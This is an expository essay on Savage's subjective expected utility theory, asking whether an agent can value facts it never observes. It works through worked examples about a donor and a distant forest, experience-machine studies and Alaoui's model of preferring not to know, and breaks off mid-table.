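# Savage's expected utility theory and agents that value a world they only observe through their senses

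## What does Savage's theory assume, and where do observations come in?

Savage's expected utility theory is a mathematical theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and economists and Bayesian statisticians treat it as one of their foundations. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) sets out seven postulates that an agent's preferences among courses of action must satisfy if the agent is to be consistent. An agent that satisfies them chooses as though it had assigned a probability to everything it is uncertain about and a number, called a utility, to every possible result, and then taken the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Bruno de Finetti had already taken a similar approach to probability, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, credit Savage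 with the first complete derivation of both probability and utility from preferences alone.

People often care about things they will never see. Someone who makes a will, for example, cares what happens to her money after she dies. This raises the questions of whether Savage's theory can describe an agent that cares about such things but has only its observations to go on, and whether his theorem still holds if the agent never learns which state of the world was the true one.

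### States, consequences and acts

Savage's theory has four ingredients: states, consequences, acts and a preference relation over the acts (Gaifman and Liu, 2018, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*).

A state is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about and does not control. Exactly one state is true. Savage's examples range from whether a particular egg is rotten to the entire past and future of the universe. In a game, a player is uncertain about what the other players will do, so MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* takes the other players' strategies as the states and the player's own strategies as the acts. An event is a set of states. If the states describe a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and "at least one egg is rotten" is an event that contains all of them except the one in which every egg is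 good.

A consequence is what an act yields in a given state, described as far as the agent cares about it. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's own illustration is a cook with five good eggs already in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that must go into the omelette or go to waste:

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs lost |
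| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

Savage's scheme can also handle uncertainty about an act's consequences and choices that come later. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage splits each of the two states in two, one for each answer, and works with four states. If a ruined omelette would force a further choice about breakfast, the list of acts should contain fuller plans than "break the egg into the bowl", such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is ruined. A whole policy of this kind counts as one act, and the agent chooses it once.

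Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act. Two states and six consequences give 36 such functions, of which the cook can carry out three. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins the five good eggs if it is good. The agent must have preferences even about acts like this, which it can only imagine, as well as about feasible acts, which it could actually carry out. The imaginary acts include most of the constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state, and these cause problems once consequences become very detailed.

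Roughly, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose the first when only those two are available. Savage wanted to determine what an agent prefers from its decisions, and he distrusted answers to introspective questions.

### The seven postulates

In plain words, the postulates are these.

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- P2: If two acts yield the same consequences outside some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
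- P3: Unless the agent treats an event as virtually impossible, supposing that the event obtains leaves its ranking of consequences as it was.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on what the prize is.
- P5: The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: Given a strict preference between two acts, and any consequence, the states divide into finitely many events so minor that putting this consequence in place of what either act yields on any one of them does not overturn the preference.
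- P7: If the agent likes an act no better than each single consequence that a second act might yield, it likes the first act no better than the second, and the same holds with "no better" changed to "no worse".

P2 grew out of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican candidate will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage found this principle about as compelling as any in the theory, but he refused to make it a postulate in that form because it would have introduced knowledge as an undefined notion. P2 serves the same purpose without that notion. An agent prefers one act to another "given" an event if it prefers the first once both acts have been altered to agree with each other everywhere outside the event. If the agent is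 indifferent between all acts given some event, Savage calls the event null, and this is what "virtually impossible" means in P3. P7 also applies to preferences given an event.

P3 depends on describing consequences in enough detail, and whoever applies the theory has to judge how much is enough. For example, a man on his way to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the bathing suit, but would switch if he learned that there would be no water nearby. This would violate P3 if owning the bathing suit or the racket were a consequence. Savage replies that the consequences are such things as a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket, and learning where the picnic is doesn't change how the man ranks these.

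P4 lets us infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if the brown egg is good than if the white egg is good thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good, and their preference should be the same if the prize is a penny. P5 rules out an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes.

Savage offers all these assumptions mainly as norms that a person can use to check her own decisions for consistency. He thought they were a crude description of how people behave, though sometimes a useful one.

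### The theorem

Suppose that an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7. Then there are a probability P, defined on every event, and a utility U, defined on every consequence, such that for any acts f and g with finitely many possible consequences:

f is at least as good as g if and only if Σ P(f yields c) · U(c) ≥ Σ P(g yields c) · U(c)

where each sum runs over the consequences c. P1 to P6 are enough for this much. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences, for which the integral ∫ U(f(s)) dP(s) over the states s replaces the sum. A proof of this kind, from conditions on preferences to an expected utility formula, is a representation theorem.

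The theorem also shows that only one probability P fits the agent's preferences. P is finitely additive, which means that if no two of a finite number of events can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The postulates do not guarantee this for an infinite sequence of events. The utility U is unique except for its origin and scale, as temperature is in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If U fits the preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other utility does.

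Utility is also bounded, meaning that the utility of every consequence lies between two fixed numbers. In 1954 Savage thought bounded utility plausible but chose not to assume it, for mathematical convenience. According to a footnote in the later edition, he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since found, to Savage's surprise, that the postulates already imply it.

The omelette table doesn't satisfy P6. It has only two states, so the cook can't divide "the egg is rotten" into negligible pieces. Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that P6 excludes every finite set of states. Savage's solution was to include more in each state. If the states also record a series of coin tosses, as long as the comparison requires, any particular sequence of heads and tails is too unlikely to matter. P6 is convenient, but expected utility doesn't require it. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a similar theorem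 from weaker conditions that allow some finite sets of states, such as one with any number of equally likely states and two consequences. By contrast, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies P1 to P5.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage's idealised agent makes one decision in its whole life, which is how to live, and the states it considers form a single enormous set, the grand world. Savage thought it ridiculous to take this literally, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. Real decisions take place in small worlds, which leave out some distinctions between grand-world states, so that each small-world state stands for a whole set of them. For example, if only the brown egg in a dozen matters, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state, but it covers 2,048 states of the world that contains all twelve eggs. Consequences become coarser in the same way. Getting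 a convertible can be a consequence in a small world, but what the car is worth to its buyer depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm and whether anyone in the family falls ill. In the grand world, then, a small-world consequence is still an act with an uncertain result. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* applies this to the omelette example, where how bad it is to have no omelette depends on what else there is to eat.

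Savage could not give a general rule for picking a good small world. He also found that a small world may satisfy all seven postulates and still give probabilities that disagree with those of the grand world. He thought this danger remote in practice, but had no usable test for it. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, holds that the agent is unaware of the finer distinctions, rather than knowing them and setting them aside, though it may still suspect that it has missed something.

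### Where observations enter

None of Savage's seven postulates mentions observation. He introduces it in his sixth chapter, after saying that he has no further postulates to propose. There, an observation is a function that assigns an observed value to each state. States that share a value form a cell, and the cells form a partition, meaning that every state lies in exactly one cell. When the agent observes, it learns only which cell contains the true state.

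An agent that expects to observe something can choose in advance a rule that assigns one of its original acts to each cell. Any such rule assigns a consequence to every state, so it is also an act in Savage's sense. Savage calls it a derived act, and the theorem applies to it unchanged.

Savage's example is a shopper deciding how many pounds of grapes to buy. She thinks the grapes are poor, fair or excellent with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and she can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds. Without more information, her best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. Before buying, she can taste a few, with five possible results. A derived act assigns one of the four purchases to each result, so there are 1,024 derived acts. The best is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the taste improves, with an expected utility of 161/128, or about 1.26. The tasting is therefore worth up to about 0.26 to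 her. If she could observe the quality itself, her expected utility could reach 2.

A free observation cannot lower the highest expected utility the agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore it. Savage discusses an apparent exception, a sick man who would rather not find out whether his illness is fatal. Savage suggests that this observation is not free, because the knowledge would make the rest of the man's life miserable.

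Observation affects which acts are feasible. The agent's behavior can depend on which cell the state is in, but not on differences between states in the same cell. A shopper who can only taste cannot carry out "three pounds if the grapes are excellent, otherwise none", although that act is still a function from states to consequences and has a place in her preference ordering.

The least informative observation is what Savage calls a null observation, which takes the same value in every state, or at least with probability one. Its partition has, in effect, a single cell, so the agent learns nothing from it.

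### Three meanings of "unobservable"

A fact can be unobservable in the weak sense that the agent does not know it before choosing. Every uncertain fact in Savage's theory is unobservable in this sense. For example, the cook does not know whether the sixth egg is rotten until she breaks it.

The agent may also never learn whether an event occurred, even after the choice. If the cook throws the egg away unbroken, she will not learn which of the two consequences in the bottom row of the table occurred. In terms of partitions, an event is unobservable in this sense when every cell that the agent's observations could ever pick out contains some states in the event and some outside it, so no observation can settle whether the event occurred. This permanent ignorance is the subject here, and "unobservable" will always have this sense from now on.

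Economists and psychologists also use the word for what an outsider studying the agent cannot see, usually the agent's beliefs. Savage imagines an investigator who wants to find out which of two eggs a man thinks is more likely to be good, and who offers him a dollar for guessing correctly. The man may know exactly what he believes, but the investigator has to infer it from his choice. An outsider can also be better informed than the agent, since an inspector may visit a place that the agent will never see.

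### A donor and a distant forest

Suppose a donor wants a distant forest protected. She will never go there and will only ever see a report, which always reads "protected", whatever has happened to the trees. Two organisations are asking for her money. Organisation X costs her 1 and protects the forest only if it is honest, which she believes with probability 0.7. Organisation Y costs her 3 and always protects the forest. Protection is worth 10 to her, in the same units as the costs.

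| Act | X is honest (probability 0.7) | X is not honest (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Give to X | forest protected, donor pays 1 | forest not protected, donor pays 1 |
| Give to Y | forest protected, donor pays 3 | forest protected, donor pays 3 |

The states are whether or not X is honest. Whether the forest survives depends partly on what the donor does, so it belongs in the consequences. Her report is a null observation because it reads the same in both states. "X is honest" is therefore an unobservable event, and she cannot make her gift depend on it. Giving to Y is a constant act that she can carry out. She can also imagine a protected forest for a payment of 1 whether or not X is honest, but nobody is offering her that. With only two states, the example is a small world, like the omelette, and P6 would require a richer set of states here too.

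The example does not yet settle what the donor cares about. If she values the forest itself at 10, she is an agent that values the world, and her utility depends on external facts whether or not she perceives them. Another donor with the same two choices might value only her observations, so that her utility depends on what she reads and what she pays. For this donor, the two cells in the top row hold the same consequence, because in both she pays 1 and reads "protected".

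## Can a consequence be a fact the agent never perceives?

A donor who cares about the forest itself needs a theory in which the forest's survival can be a consequence, although she will never see it. Savage's text is ambiguous about whether it can be. He first defines a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, which sounds like something she experiences. On the next page he lists what consequences might involve, including money, health, God's will, how other people fare, and finally "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". People can be concerned about others they will never hear from again, so the list seems to include the forest's survival. But in the next sentence he suggests calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", and the forest's survival is not a state of any person.

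Savage's omelette table contains a consequence that nobody perceives. If the cook throws the sixth egg away unbroken, everything she sees and tastes is the same whether the egg was good or rotten. Savage still gives the act two different consequences, because in one state she has destroyed a good egg. The table allows her to care about the egg, though if she doesn't, the two consequences have the same utility for her. In his picnic example, however, the consequences are experiences, such as a swim with friends.

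Modica takes "states of the person" strictly. In the models he studies, a consequence's description can't include the state of the world, so "umbrella in the rain" does not qualify. Neither does "umbrella", because an umbrella is not a state of the person holding it. "Getting pleasantly wet" qualifies, whether it comes from a cold shower in hot weather or a hot shower in cold weather. Modica wants to separate a person's beliefs about the weather from their tastes. When he quotes Savage's passage, he leaves out the list that includes the well-being of others. If he is right, the forest can matter only through some effect on the donor.

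The two descriptions are consistent if a person's state can include facts she hasn't noticed. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if nobody tells her for a week. In the same sense, "having paid 3 and saved the forest" is a state of the donor. This looser reading also makes better sense of the omelette table, where "having destroyed a good egg" is true of the cook whether or not she finds out.

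### Three ways to understand consequences

The formal theory is compatible with at least three views of what a consequence is. On one view, states and consequences are both parts of the world, and the agent has sorted the facts into matters of belief and matters of preference. The donor example mostly fits this. She has beliefs about whether X is honest and preferences about whether the forest survives. She also believes the forest will survive with probability 0.7 if she gives to X, but we can derive this from the act by adding up the probabilities of the states in which giving to X saves the forest. The theory can't represent doubts about the sorting itself, such as the donor being unsure whether X's honesty is among the things she cares about for their own sake. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide that beforehand.

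Another view is that consequences are levels of happiness. This makes P3 easy to accept, because more happiness is better than less whatever else is true. But if happiness is a feeling, the forest can't be a consequence, and neither can the wasted egg, since the cook feels the same whether the egg she threw away was good or rotten. We could stretch "happiness" to mean how well things are going by the agent's own standards, including things she never sees. But a level of happiness would then be little more than a level of utility, which the theorem is supposed to derive from preferences.

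On a third view, consequences are complete worlds, just as states are, and an act takes one world to another. This fits well with theories that treat an action as an intervention that changes the world. A complete world includes every forest, whether or not anyone is looking at it. But constant acts become very strange, because a constant act would produce the same complete world no matter what the world was like before.

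Of these views, only the one that equates consequences with felt happiness rules out consequences the agent never perceives. It is also the worst fit for Savage's own table.

### Two donors

The two donors from the forest example can share one description of the consequences, in which each consequence records whether the forest survives, what the report reads and what the donor pays. For the donor who values the world, utility is 10 if the forest survives and 0 otherwise, minus what she pays. For the donor who values her observations, utility is 10 if the report reads "protected" and 0 otherwise, minus what she pays. Both assign probability 0.7 to X being honest.

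| Donor | Utility of X if X is honest | Utility of X if X is not honest | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the world | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Values her observations | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The first donor gives to Y and the second gives to X. Both organisations lead to the same report in every state, so the first donor can't be choosing Y for the sake of the report. She pays 2 more to raise the forest's chance of survival from 0.7 to 1, which is worth 3 to her. She would switch to X if she thought the probability that it was honest was above 0.8. The second donor would give to X even if she were certain it was a fraud, because it costs less and the report is the same.

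Savage's theory allows both donors. They have the same beliefs and maximise expected utility over the same consequences, but they assign different utilities to those consequences. The postulates neither require utility to depend on what the agent perceives nor forbid it. For the second donor, we could leave the forest out of the description of the consequences, and giving to X would then be a constant act. We can't tell from the choice alone which donor we are dealing with, since someone who valued the forest at only 5 would also give to X.

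A donor might instead want to *believe* that the forest is safe. This differs from wanting to read that it is safe, because she knows the report reads "protected" whatever happens and so learns nothing from it. Suppose her peace of mind is worth 10 times the probability she assigns to the forest's survival. Then X is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to her and Y is worth 10 − 3 = 7, the same values as for the donor who values the forest itself.

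### The experience machine

Philosophers have mostly used a thought experiment to ask which donor real people resemble. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted. She would plug in for two years at a time, but she would not remember doing so, and everything would seem real. In his 1989 version she plugs in for life, and his examples of experiences include writing a great poem and bringing about world peace. Nozick thought that people would choose reality, and that they should.

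According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated Nozick's 1974 scenario as a decisive argument against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If people turn down a more pleasant life to live in the real world, they seem to value something besides experience. Most people do turn it down. Dan Weijers's 2014 study found that 84% of students preferred reality, and Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 71% did when given a shorter version of the scenario.

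People might instead refuse to enter the machine because they prefer to keep the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 1994 Kolber suggested reversing the question by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine. If people value reality for its own sake, about as many should choose to leave as refuse to enter in the original version.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested a reversed scenario. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to unplug. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that there were three versions, with 24 students for each. In one, your real life is in a maximum-security prison. In another, you are really a multimillionaire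 artist in Monaco. The third doesn't describe your real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality, but it doesn't break this figure down by version. The breakdown matters because someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend her life in prison. The other two versions are better tests because they gave the students no such reason to stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that we can't assume people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality. In a more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) appeals to risk aversion as well as status quo bias.

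Weijers tried to remove the bias in another way. In his 2014 study, he also asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life, and had most of her enjoyable experiences, in the machine, and 55% chose the machine. He attributes the 40-point shift from Nozick's version to three changes: 16 points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the stranger's divided life. Only the last directly measures the effect of removing status quo bias, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken it.

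These results weaken the claim that almost everyone prefers reality. But 45% of the students chose reality for the stranger, even though it meant a less pleasant life. That is enough to show that some people value facts they do not perceive.

Weijers also suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their relationships. In a later survey of 140 people in the United States, 42% thought that accepting a permanent place in the machine was the best thing they could do for themselves. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had accepted places in machines of their own and would no longer be in contact with them. Of these, 68% said they should accept. Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The increase may be because people value contact with the real people they love, since the machine offers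 the same experiences in both surveys, including time with improved versions of those people. But life outside would also feel lonelier without family and friends, which would give even someone who cared only about experience a reason to accept.

### Morality and identical experiences

The debate about hedonism concerns what is good for the person choosing, so researchers try to screen out other concerns. In Weijers's 2014 study, 34% of those who refused the machine had rejected some part of the story. Some people worry, for example, that the machine will break down, which the story rules out. Others refuse because of their responsibilities to other people, like the philosopher in Löhr's 2018 study who answered that he could not ignore his husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats moral answers like this as failures to follow the instructions, since Nozick asked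 his readers to ignore such duties. In Savage's theory, however, utility covers everything a person cares about, including duties to others. Worrying about a breakdown is still a mistake, but refusing to abandon one's family is evidence of caring about what happens outside one's own experience.

A more direct test compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In an example by Shelly Kagan from 1994, a successful businessman is happy because his family loves him and his community respects him. In the other life, he has the same experiences, but everyone around him is deceiving him for their own gain. Anyone who thinks the first life is better values something the businessman never perceives. The comparison has the same structure as the one between the two five-egg omelettes, with and without a wasted egg.

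In 2017, Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and more than 90% said the stranger should choose the one in touch with reality. But Rowland did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Also, when the experiences are identical, a person gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost sure that only experience matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Such a preference may be very weak. By contrast, the donor who gives to Y pays 2 more for a difference she will never see.

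### Preferring not to know

So far, the donor who values the forest does not care whether she ever finds out what happened to it. *The value of useless information* (Alaoui, 2012) studies people who do care whether they find out. One example is the prenatal test for Huntington's disease, which is incurable. If one parent has the disease, the child has a 50% chance of developing it, but usually so late in life that the parents may never learn whether the child did. Many parents prefer not to have the test.

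Alaoui starts from the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which agents choose between lotteries with known probabilities. He adds a second kind of prize. An agent may receive an outcome and see it, or he may receive a lottery whose result he will never see, and in that case the lottery itself is his prize. In the simplest version of the model, the agent ranks his options by

W = Σ qᵢ · u(zᵢ) + Σ rⱼ · u(v⁻¹(E v(fⱼ)))

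Here qᵢ is the probability that the agent gets the outcome zᵢ and sees it, and rⱼ is the probability that he gets the lottery fⱼ and never sees its result. The first sum is ordinary expected utility. To value an unseen lottery, the agent takes its expected utility using a second function, v, and finds the certain outcome he considers equally good, v⁻¹(E v(fⱼ)). He then values that outcome with u. If u and v are the same function, he doesn't care whether he sees the result. If u is more concave than v, he is more averse to risk when he will see the result than when he won't, so he prefers not to see it.

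In the forest example, suppose that z is the share of the forest that survives, from 0 to 1, and that the donor has v(z) = z and u(z) = 10√z. Saving the whole forest is still worth 10 to her. If she were going to learn the result, giving to X would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and giving to Y would be worth 7, so she would give to Y. If she is never going to learn the result, a 0.7 chance of saving the whole forest is as good to her as saving 70% of it for certain. Giving to X is then worth 10√0.7 − 1, or about 7.37, so she gives to X. Unlike the donor who values only her observations, she cares how honest X is. If she thought the probability that X was honest was below 0.64, she would give to Y.

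Alaoui applies the model to a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which people decided how much they and a stranger would receive. In the basic version, a participant could take 6 and leave the stranger 1, or they could both have 5. Of 19 participants, 14 (74%) chose the equal split. In the other version, the participant still received 6 or 5, but a coin toss determined which choice gave the stranger 5 and which gave the stranger 1. The participant could look at the result for free before choosing, and otherwise would never learn what the stranger received. Of 32 participants, 14 did not look, and 12 of those 14 took the 6. Among the 16 participants whose coin toss produced the same payoffs as the basic version, only 6 (38%) chose the equal split.

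People who cared only about their own payment would have taken the 6 in both versions. People who cared equally about a stranger's payment whether or not they could see it would have looked, since looking was free. Alaoui's model allows for people who care about the stranger but would rather be left with a chance that the stranger did well than find out. The samples are small, though, and the same results could come from people who wanted an excuse to be selfish.

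Alaoui argues that Savage can't account for a preference to remain in doubt by adding "known" or "in doubt" to the description of each consequence. In Alaoui's example, a cook doesn't know whether he has served his guests a good omelette. If he is certain that it was good, being told so makes no difference to him, so "good, but in doubt" must have the same utility as "good, and known". The same is true of a bad omelette. His expected utility is then the same whether or not he finds out, whatever the probability that the omelette was good, so he can't prefer to remain in doubt.

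This argument assumes that people don't care about observing something they are already certain of. A donor who would love to see the forest, even though she knows it is there, is an exception, but we can describe her preferences by adding "seen" or "unseen" to the consequences. A donor who cares about her own doubt over whether the forest survived is harder to describe. Her consequences would have to include how likely she thinks it is that the forest survived, but Savage's theorem is supposed to derive her probabilities from her preferences.

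## Does the theorem require the agent to observe the state?

Savage's theorem applies to the donor who values the forest as long as her preferences satisfy his postulates, even though she will never find out whether Organisation X was honest. The theorem concerns a ranking of functions from states to consequences, and an agent can have such a ranking without ever learning which state is true. We can check this by looking at what each step of the proof uses.

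P6 needs more than two states, so suppose the donor's states also record an endless series of coin tosses that a machine carries out in a sealed room. Nobody will ever see how the coins land. The donor thinks the coins are fair and have nothing to do with X.

### Ranking events by bets

A bet on an event is an act that yields a prize if the event occurs and something worse if it doesn't. If the agent would rather bet on event A than on event B, Savage takes this to mean that the agent considers A more likely. P4 ensures that this preference doesn't depend on which prize is used.

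The proof uses only a person's preference between two bets. In Savage's example, a man holding two eggs has that preference while the eggs are still whole. Someone has to open them only so that he can collect his dollar.

The donor's gift to X is a bet on an unobservable event. The forest is protected if X is honest and unprotected if X is dishonest, and she pays 1 either way. Suppose another organisation, Z, also charges 1 and protects the forest unless the machine's first two tosses both land heads. If the donor prefers Z to X, she thinks two heads in a row are less likely than X being dishonest. She makes this comparison without learning anything about the tosses or about X, and her report will read "protected" whatever she does.

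A bet that paid the donor a dollar if X was honest would be different, because receiving the dollar would tell her that X was honest. If X's honesty is unobservable, nobody can settle this bet, so nobody can offer it to her. But it is still a function from states to consequences, so the theorem requires her to rank it. What an outsider could learn from such bets is a separate question.

P1 implies that the agent can compare any two events by likelihood and that these comparisons are transitive. P3 ensures that no event is less likely than an impossible one, and P5 ensures that a certain event is more likely than an impossible one. P2 ensures that if A is more likely than B, it stays more likely when a third event that overlaps neither is added to both. Savage compares this to adding a consolation prize to bets on A and B. If both bets also pay out when the third event occurs, the agent has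 no reason to change which bet it prefers.

### From a ranking to numbers

A ranking with these properties may still not correspond to any probability. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five states, as Gaifman and Liu note. P6 excludes such cases. It implies that if A is more likely than B, we can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that adding any one of them to B still leaves B less likely than A.

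Savage defends this with his long sequences of coin tosses, and the coin need not be fair. De Finetti had assumed directly that the states divide into any number of equally likely events, which Savage thought people could fairly call ad hoc. Savage asks his reader to imagine tossing the coin herself, but his argument works just as well for coins in a sealed room, because it depends only on how she ranks bets on the sequences.

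The proof then constructs equally likely events. Savage divides an event into two parts and a small remainder, chosen so that either part together with the remainder is at least as likely as the other part. He then divides the remainder between the parts in the same way, leaving a new remainder at most half as likely as the old one, and repeats this step without end. Gaifman and Liu describe the remainder as a margin of error that becomes as small as we like. Repeating the whole procedure on each half gives four equally likely events, then eight, and so on.

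*Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) shows how to get a probability from these events. If we divide the states into 2ⁿ equally likely events, each must have probability 1/2ⁿ. We can then count how many of them together are as likely as the event we are interested in. With eight events, the donor thinks "X is honest" is more likely than any five combined and less likely than any six, so its probability is between 0.625 and 0.75. With 1,024, it is more likely than any 716 and less likely than any 717, so its probability is between about 0.6992 and 0.7002. As n grows, the range narrows to 0.7. Each comparison is between two bets, and the donor can make all of them without seeing any of the tosses.

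### From gambles to utilities

Savage next groups acts with finitely many possible consequences into what he calls gambles. He proves that the agent is indifferent between two such acts if they yield the same consequences with the same probabilities. To prove this, he exchanges equally likely pieces of one act until it becomes the other, and no exchange makes the act better or worse.

The agent must therefore treat a hidden event and a visible event of equal probability as interchangeable. For example, the donor must be indifferent between an option that protects the forest if X is honest and one that protects it if a public draw with a 0.7 chance of success succeeds, provided the consequences are otherwise the same. If she prefers the draw because she can watch it, the consequences must include watching it.

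Savage can now assign utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. He picks two consequences, one better than the other, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. For any consequence ranked between them, there is exactly one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that consequence for certain and taking a gamble that yields the better consequence with probability p and the worse one otherwise. The utility of the consequence is p. For consequences outside this range, he uses a wider pair and converts the result to the original scale.

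We can set the donor's utility at 1 for a protected forest with a payment of 1, and at 0 for an unprotected forest with the same payment. She would switch from Y to X if she thought the probability of X being honest was above 0.8, so a protected forest with a payment of 3 has utility 0.8. On this scale, giving to X has an expected utility of 0.7 and giving to Y has 0.8. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1 gives the earlier figures of 6 and 7. We found her utility by asking which gambles she would accept, which didn't require resolving any of them.

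P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. Suppose each consequence is the share of the forest that survives, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Savage divides the range of utility into narrow bands and groups the states in which the act's utility falls in the same band. P7 ensures that the act is no better than one that gives every state the utility at the top of its band, and no worse than one that gives every state the utility at the bottom. These two limits differ by the width of one band, so as the bands narrow, the only value left for the act is its expected utility.

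An agent can satisfy P1 to P6 and still violate P7, though Denti calls P7 technical and "without essential meaning". In Savage's example, the consequences are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The agent values an act at the expected number plus the probability of getting a number arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the states are the positive integers, and each has probability 0 but the even ones together have probability 1/2, which finite additivity allows.

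An act that yields 0 on odd numbers and 1 − 1/n on each even number n is then worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the agent, more than any single consequence. Raising the 0 to 1/2 gives an improved act worth 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4. The agent prefers the original act to every consequence of the improved act, yet prefers the improved act to the original, which violates P7. The preferences are the same whether or not the agent ever learns which integer is the true state, so the violation has nothing to do with observation.

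### Preferences given an event nobody observes

The word "given" may seem to imply knowledge. Savage says that the probability of C given B can be regarded as the probability a person would assign to C after observing B. But the donor will never observe that X is honest, so it might seem meaningless to ask what she prefers given that X is honest.

Savage answers by restating the later choice as a present choice among acts. Suppose someone must choose between f and g after finding out whether B occurred. They are in effect choosing now among four acts: f in either case, g in either case, f if B occurs and g if it doesn't, or g if B occurs and f if it doesn't. If one of the best of these four acts has the same consequences as f when B occurs, then f is at least as good as g given B.

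For the donor, let B be "X is honest".

| Act | Utility if X is honest | Utility if X is not honest | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to X in either case | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Give to Y in either case | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Give to X if it is honest, otherwise to Y | 9 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Give to Y if X is honest, otherwise to X | 7 | −1 | 4.6 |

The best act gives to X if X is honest, so the donor prefers X to Y given that X is honest. She can't carry out this act because she can't tell whether X is honest, but her preference for it is enough to define this conditional preference. Conditional probability works the same way. The probability of C given B is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B, which is defined for any B with positive probability, whether or not anyone could observe B.

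### Statistics with a hidden parameter

The grape shopper's best plan follows a simple rule: for each possible observation, choose the act with the highest expected utility given that observation.

After his chapter on observation, Savage discusses what he calls partition problems, in which the consequences of each act depend on a quantity that is "typically not subject to observation", and the agent observes something related to it instead. According to Savage, these were the only decision problems that statisticians of his time studied systematically. Statisticians call the hidden quantity a parameter and the penalty for acting wrongly a loss. The loss depends on the parameter, which the statistician never sees. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* traces the economists' model of a rational agent back through Savage to the statistician Abraham Wald, who had treated statistics as a matter of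 deciding what to do.

One common loss is proportional to the square of the error, (u − û)², where u is the true number and û the estimate. Suppose an ecologist has to estimate how many trees stood in a forest that has since burned down. After studying the surviving records, she thinks that there were 1,000 with probability 0.25 and 2,000 with probability 0.75. Her expected loss is

E(u − û)² = Var(u) + (E(u) − û)²

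Var(u), the variance of u, does not depend on her estimate, so she minimizes her expected loss by making the last term zero, which means estimating the expected number, 1,750. She knows that this can't be the true number, and nobody can go back and count the trees, but her expected loss is still a definite number, 187,500.

Savage warns that if u can be arbitrarily large, so can the squared-error loss, which makes utility unbounded. He regards squared error as a convenient approximation that works when very large errors are improbable enough to ignore.

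An observer may never learn even the cost of an observation. A researcher who pays for an experiment in advance usually knows what it cost, but Savage gives the example of a short experiment that exposes young people to large doses of X-rays. The harm might not appear for half a century, or for generations, by which time the researcher may be dead. Savage includes this harm in the cost of the experiment, and the researcher needs only a probability and a utility for it to take it into account.

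### The donor buys an audit

Suppose the donor can have X audited before she gives. If X is honest, the audit comes back clean with probability 0.9, and if it isn't, with probability 0.2. There are now four combinations to consider, leaving out the coin tosses:

| State | Probability | What happens if she gives to X after a clean audit and otherwise to Y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X honest, audit clean | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | forest protected, donor pays 1 | 9 |
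| X honest, audit not clean | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | forest protected, donor pays 3 | 7 |
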